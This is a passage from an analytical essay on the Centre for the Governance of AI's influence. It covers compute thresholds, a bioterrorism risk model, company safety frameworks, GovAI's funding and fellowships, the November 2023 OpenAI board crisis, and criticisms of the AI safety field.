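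Suppose someone takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and gives it 10,000 times more inference, which is four tenfold increases. At the low end, each tenfold increase is worth 3 times more training, so the model performs like one trained with 81 times more compute, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the high end, it performs like one trained with 10^28 FLOP. Ord's own example falls in between, at 10^27. Few people could afford this for everyday use, but someone planning an attack might need only a few good answers.

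Ord would still keep the training-compute thresholds. Extra inference often stops helping after a few tenfold increases, and it helps large models too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training. He wants regulators to test models with a generous inference budget, and notes that the EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference into account. He also considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would complicate the rule. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could monitor models in use, researchers are converging on a similar view, that training compute is still a useful first screen but isn't enough on its own.

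### From a test result to a death toll

Regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to test, but someone still has to judge how alarming a bad result is. Threat modelling is an attempt to answer this by describing, step by step, how a harm could happen. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies it to one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group uses an engineered virus to start an epidemic.

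The calculation has six inputs:

1. the number of people with a given level of training;
2. the share of them who could make a virus;
3. the share whom the authorities would stop;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

The first five give a yearly probability, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps with planning. Without new safeguards, the estimates change as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets:

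| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year is an average over many possible years, most of them with no attack. At 1.0% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is nearly 10%, up from about 1.5%. Dividing 12,000 by the added annual probability of 0.85 percentage points implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti's input is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The figures may differ because the results come from simulations over wide, skewed ranges, so multiplying the middle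 values of those ranges need not reproduce the results.

The inputs come from past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists and security experts. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) then reviewed the report and gave their own numbers. Their medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, half of Righetti's figure. The reviewers had just read Righetti's estimates, so their broad agreement is weaker support than if they had reached it independently.

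The ranges are too wide to decide from the 1.0% figure whether a company should release a model. The method is more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts who differ tenfold on the final risk can check whether they disagree about how many people have the skill or how many would want to use it. Righetti also converts the added deaths into about $100 billion of damage, which matches the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework, so readers can compare the estimate with a limit a company has set for itself.

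Experts may also misjudge when AI will acquire the abilities in such a scenario. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed specialists and forecasters on how better language models would affect the risk of epidemics. GovAI reports that models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030. This is good evidence that their timelines were too long. It is weaker evidence about the number of attacks, because a model can do well on a test without making a novice competent in a laboratory.

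### Who checks a company's promises?

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps them. GovAI researchers have studied compliance reviews, in which an independent party examines whether a company is following its own framework. A review could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it would not show whether the test was any good, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The people who set the limits therefore matter as much as the reviewers. In another GovAI survey, experts generally agreed that several groups should set the limits together.

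GovAI researchers also examined policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI first announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

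There is a respectable argument for such clauses. Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote that a capability is dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that refuses to provide it loses customers without protecting anyone.

When companies judge a new model's risk against models already released, the risk they accept can rise step by step. Company A releases a slightly riskier model, company B relaxes its safeguards to match, and A then uses B's model as its new baseline. Each step adds little risk, but the total may pass a level that both companies once called unacceptable. This is Dafoe's race argument applied to company policy. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but a company that kept to one alone could lose business without making anyone safer,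 which is a reason to put the limit in law.

### Concentrated power or resilience

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave feedback on the 2023 paper and then criticized its approach in an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't prevent misuse. He argues that a government that insists on safety during development must therefore control who may have the model at all. Large companies and states would keep full access, and everyone else would depend on them. Howard would instead regulate harmful uses and keep models widely available so that society can defend itself.

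Anderljung and colleagues had listed concentrated power, abuse by governments and regulatory capture among the risks of their proposal. They suggested wide access to low-risk systems and action against abuses of market dominance, but left open how to check the regulator's own power. Howard's objection is strongest against licensing, which the EU, California and New York have not adopted. It still applies to limits on publishing a model's weights. The 2023 paper considered minimal requirements of this kind even for models somewhat below a compute threshold, because others could train them further.

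Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust restriction for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. That leaves time to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider this safer than keeping powerful models in a few hands, because a single leak can defeat that defence.

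AI's abilities have since grown very quickly. In late 2026, AI agents often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their argument concerns adoption, and that these new abilities do not by themselves change how a hospital is run. This answer is fair for the economy but weaker for attacks, because a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while hospitals and power companies have to adopt new defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect institutions to adopt things slowly.

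The two approaches can also work together. Anderljung and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which is a form of resilience. They also accept that if millions of people could afford to build dangerous models, governments should put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

### Which laws did GovAI influence?

The dates suggest a link between the 2023 paper and later laws. In July 2023 it gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, Biden's order used the same number that October, and California's law followed. But the number can't be credited to GovAI alone, because the paper had authors at several AI companies and universities. It was also an obvious choice for anyone who wanted a round number that was probably above the compute used to train any existing model. GovAI didn't invent the idea of licensing either, as the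 paper quotes an earlier call for it by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND.

Heim and Koessler published their defence of compute thresholds after Biden's order and after EU negotiators had settled on 10^25, so it can't have influenced either decision. It may have helped the idea withstand criticism, but that is harder to prove.

GovAI's part in applying the EU Act is better documented. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code of practice, and GovAI reports that other staff advised the Commission's research service on the Act's scope. These roles show that GovAI had access to the people writing the details, but not which details it changed. Comparing successive drafts of the code with GovAI's advice would be a better test of its influence.

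## Funding, fellowships and careers as routes to influence

Research on AI governance has little effect until someone with power acts on it. Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* explains how he expected this to happen. He wrote that researchers, chief executives, generals or heads of state will at some point make the decisions that matter. Research helps if it leaves them with useful assets, such as a technical solution, a shared sense of the danger or a competent adviser.

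### Written answers or trained people

Under what Dafoe calls the product model, funders pay researchers for written answers to particular questions. Vaccine research fits this model, because everyone knows in advance what a working vaccine is for. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from the work's effects on the researchers, who learn the subject, meet one another and earn a reputation. Some of them move into jobs where they can advise on real decisions. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from benefits other than the written answer. He thought the written product mattered more in technical safety research, but still made up less than half of the value.

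His reason is that nobody can write the plan years ahead. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few powerful men shaped the attempts to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost scuttled the most serious plan, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch distorted it when he presented it to the United Nations. A blueprint from the 1930s would have been useless by then, but an expert whom President Truman trusted could have adapted to events.

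The two models define success differently. A product succeeds if, for example, a regulator adopts the threshold that a paper recommends. Under the field-building model, a paper that nobody reads can still succeed if its author later gives a minister good advice. This makes the second model hard to test, because the number of former fellows in government doesn't show whether they made better decisions than the people who would otherwise have had their jobs.

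Dafoe still wanted researchers to focus on writing good papers, because that builds their competence and credibility. He also expected the product model to fit better as problems became urgent and required written solutions. That has happened since 2020. Officials now must interpret AI laws, and companies need workable safety frameworks to comply with them. An estimate of 80% is probably too high for this kind of work.

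### Who pays

GovAI's early money came mostly from Open Philanthropy. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, about 80% of the total from its three listed funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds over $170,000.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double its 2024 spending. About 60% went on staff, including fellows, and about 20% on offices and equipment. GovAI lists its funders that year as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors on two giving platforms, but does not say how much each gave.

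Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists a $2.8 million grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for research and for training people to enter the field. This equals about 24% of GovAI's spending that year. The funder's share could be higher, because Open Philanthropy also supported GovAI in May 2025 with a sum that the page does not give. If that grant was as large as the June one, the two would equal 47% of the year's spending. The share could also be lower, because GovAI may spread a grant over several years. GovAI planned to expand its research team by another 25–50% in 2026, but has not yet published accounts for that year.

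GovAI has said it will refuse donations it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. A critic in the EA community objected that GovAI would make this judgement while tempted by the money, and suggested that any donation from outside EA should need the whole board's consent.

This suggestion assumes that EA money is free of company interests, but two EA donors invested in Anthropic in 2021. They are Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their investments do not show that either has influenced GovAI's conclusions, but a rule against company money would not exclude a donor who owns part of a company. GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules apply to Michael Aird, a GovAI affiliate who directs the AI programme at Longview,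 but not to a donor's investments.

### What the fellowships achieve

GovAI's largest training programme is a three-month fellowship in London or Washington. Each fellow carries out a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people already working in the field. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025.

GovAI gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The higher figure fits better with GovAI's forecast of about 100 fellows in 2026, which it calls an increase of nearly 25%. Growth to 100 would be a 23% increase from 81 but a 35% increase from 74. If there were 81 fellows, about one application in 220 led to a place.

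About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are studying, hold temporary posts or work in other fields, including AI safety.

The 60% figure does not show how many of these people owe their careers to GovAI. People who win such competitive places are likely to be able and determined, and might have found similar jobs without the fellowship. A better test would compare fellows with the applicants GovAI narrowly rejected, who should resemble them in most other ways. If, for example, 45% of those applicants also had AI governance jobs a year later, the fellowship would have raised a fellow's chances by about 15 percentage points, which is a useful effect but only a quarter of the 60% figure.

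Even comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants could mislead. If a ministry has one vacancy and a GovAI fellow gets it instead of a rejected applicant, the field has not gained a person. The benefit would then depend on whether the fellow does the job better. In 2025 GovAI built its first full database of alumni careers, and adding the narrowly rejected applicants would make the comparison possible.

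Clay examined more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including GovAI's, and found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. Clay considered this inefficient. It may be, but a second fellowship can still be useful if it covers a different subject, as when a researcher learns about language models in one programme and about Congress in the next.

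GovAI also trains people in ways that depend less on research. It had 15 visiting Research Scholars in 2025, each staying for a year, and it lent some staff to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD. For 2026 it planned a fellowship track for people in communications, operations and advocacy, and a part-time course for US congressional and executive staff. In a notice for its US policy course, GovAI (2026) lists the National Security Council, the Senate and the Commerce Department among the places where its alumni, affiliates and staff have worked, but some of them may have worked there before they had any connection with GovAI.

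### Four careers

Four people show how such careers can develop. Their posts in late 2026 come from GovAI's *Team* page.

| | Connection to GovAI | Other posts | Main post in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder, former director, now an affiliate | Academic posts at Yale and Oxford | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, Google DeepMind |
| Helen Toner | Former research affiliate, now on the board | Open Philanthropy; OpenAI's board, 2021–2023 | Interim executive director, CSET |
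| Jade Leung | Helped to found and lead it, now an affiliate | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute |
| Markus Anderljung | Former research director, still on the staff | UK Cabinet Office; vice-chair for the EU's code of practice | Principal Researcher, GovAI |

Leung's career comes closest to the one Dafoe had in mind. She works at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, and also advises the prime minister on AI. She has technical staff, knowledge of how an AI company works and access to the head of a government. Her advice is private, so outsiders cannot tell how often the prime minister takes it.

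Anderljung worked in the Cabinet Office on loan from GovAI, and later helped draft the EU's code while running GovAI's research. Such arrangements let a think tank learn how officials work without losing an experienced researcher. They also mean that people at GovAI help write rules and then advise companies on how to follow them. In 2025 GovAI gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and it planned research for 2026 on how the companies could comply with the new laws.

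These are some of the field's best-known careers, so they show what a former GovAI researcher can do but are weak evidence of what most do.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Toner had the most direct power of the four, and her case is the hardest for the field-building model. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it. The board controlled a nonprofit with a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive.

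On 17 November 2023 Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to remove Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Sutskever changed his mind, and within five days Altman had agreed to return and Toner and McCauley had given up their board seats.

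In his essay, Dafoe calls for experts with trusted access to those who have power "in the room". Toner and McCauley had votes as well as access, and they still lost. Their formal authority depended on employees, who stood to gain from a planned share sale, and on Microsoft, which supplied the computers. A defender of Dafoe's model can reply that the directors made avoidable mistakes, such as giving the staff little explanation and having no successor the staff would accept. On this view, the board needed more of the political skill that the field is meant to develop.

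The case is also an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety before profit. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Toner later gave examples of the mistrust, saying that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed directors about safety procedures. If she is right, safety and trust were hard to separate, because a board cannot oversee safety procedures if it receives false information about them.

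Drawing on the crisis, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments had to regulate. Both now sit on GovAI's four-person board, which no longer includes Toby Ord.

### Influence from inside Google

Dafoe's influence depends on his position at Google DeepMind. In a 2024 biography in *Select Recorded Talks*, he said that he oversaw the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its risk assessments and its plans for reducing risks. He was then Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. His current title replaces "safety" with "strategy", but that alone does not show that his duties have changed.

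Google reorganised its AI work around him in the summer of 2026. In August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis would hand the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Google then decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its lobbying and public policy division in early September. The team tests whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, staff warned managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the model builders were doing. Google refused some requests to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind.

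Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its staff numbers. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over safety. None of these reports mentions Dafoe's team, and GovAI still lists him at Google DeepMind. But his duties in 2024 overlapped with the work of King's team, so the move may affect him even if his own staff have not moved.

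*Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how Alex Turner, another former DeepMind employee, campaigned inside the company against Google's AI deal with the Pentagon. Turner lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, and eventually tried messaging the chief executive, but Google signed the deal. Turner had no formal power over the contract. Dafoe may do better because his job includes advising on policy, but executives are free to ignore his advice too.

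### Criticism of the network

Brendan Bordelon's (2023) Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, brought wide attention to the field's funding. Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon that such advisers shifted attention from present harms such as bias to speculative catastrophes, and that the resulting rules could favour leading companies with links to the same funder.

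Scientific societies have long paid for fellows in Congress, and an office short of technical staff may prefer a funded expert to none. The fellows also answer to the politicians they work for. But politicians can judge advice properly only if they know who is paying for it, and a funder can influence policy through its choice of fellows without giving them any instructions. Dafoe states this aim openly in his essay. His list of assets includes prestige for people with "thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks from AI", which requires someone to judge whose perspectives are thoughtful.

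Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made a deeper criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another, so that people with similar moral convictions produce the knowledge claims, judge them and carry them into companies and governments. This criticism applies directly to the field-building model. If a fellowship selects people who already find AI risk convincing, the fellows' later agreement is weak evidence that the risk is real.

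Dafoe had seen part of this danger. He wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". GovAI's work on jobs and data centres has since given outside economists and officials more chances to check its findings. Fully answering Ahmed and colleagues would mean funding and appointing capable people who think the field is wrong.

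Some people in business and government accuse the field of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Activists such as Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, make nearly the opposite complaint, that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies to demand that they stop. An expert who hopes for a job at Anthropic or DeepMind has a reason to soften criticism of those companies, and GovAI counts such jobs among its successes.

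Sacks blames the field for rules that are too strict, while activists blame it for weak ones. Both could be right about a law that burdened small firms and imposed little on large ones, but California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues. AI companies also disagreed over a stricter Californian bill in 2024, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and Anthropic cautiously supported after amendments. Activists have a better case that the rules are weak, since California, New York and the EU all declined to require licences, but industry lobbying and legislators' own doubts can explain that even if researchers were not timid.

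GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules do not cover the hope of a future job, so they do not resolve concerns about its independence. Publishing the advice it gives companies on their safety frameworks would help more, because outsiders could then see how often GovAI recommends something a company does not want to do.
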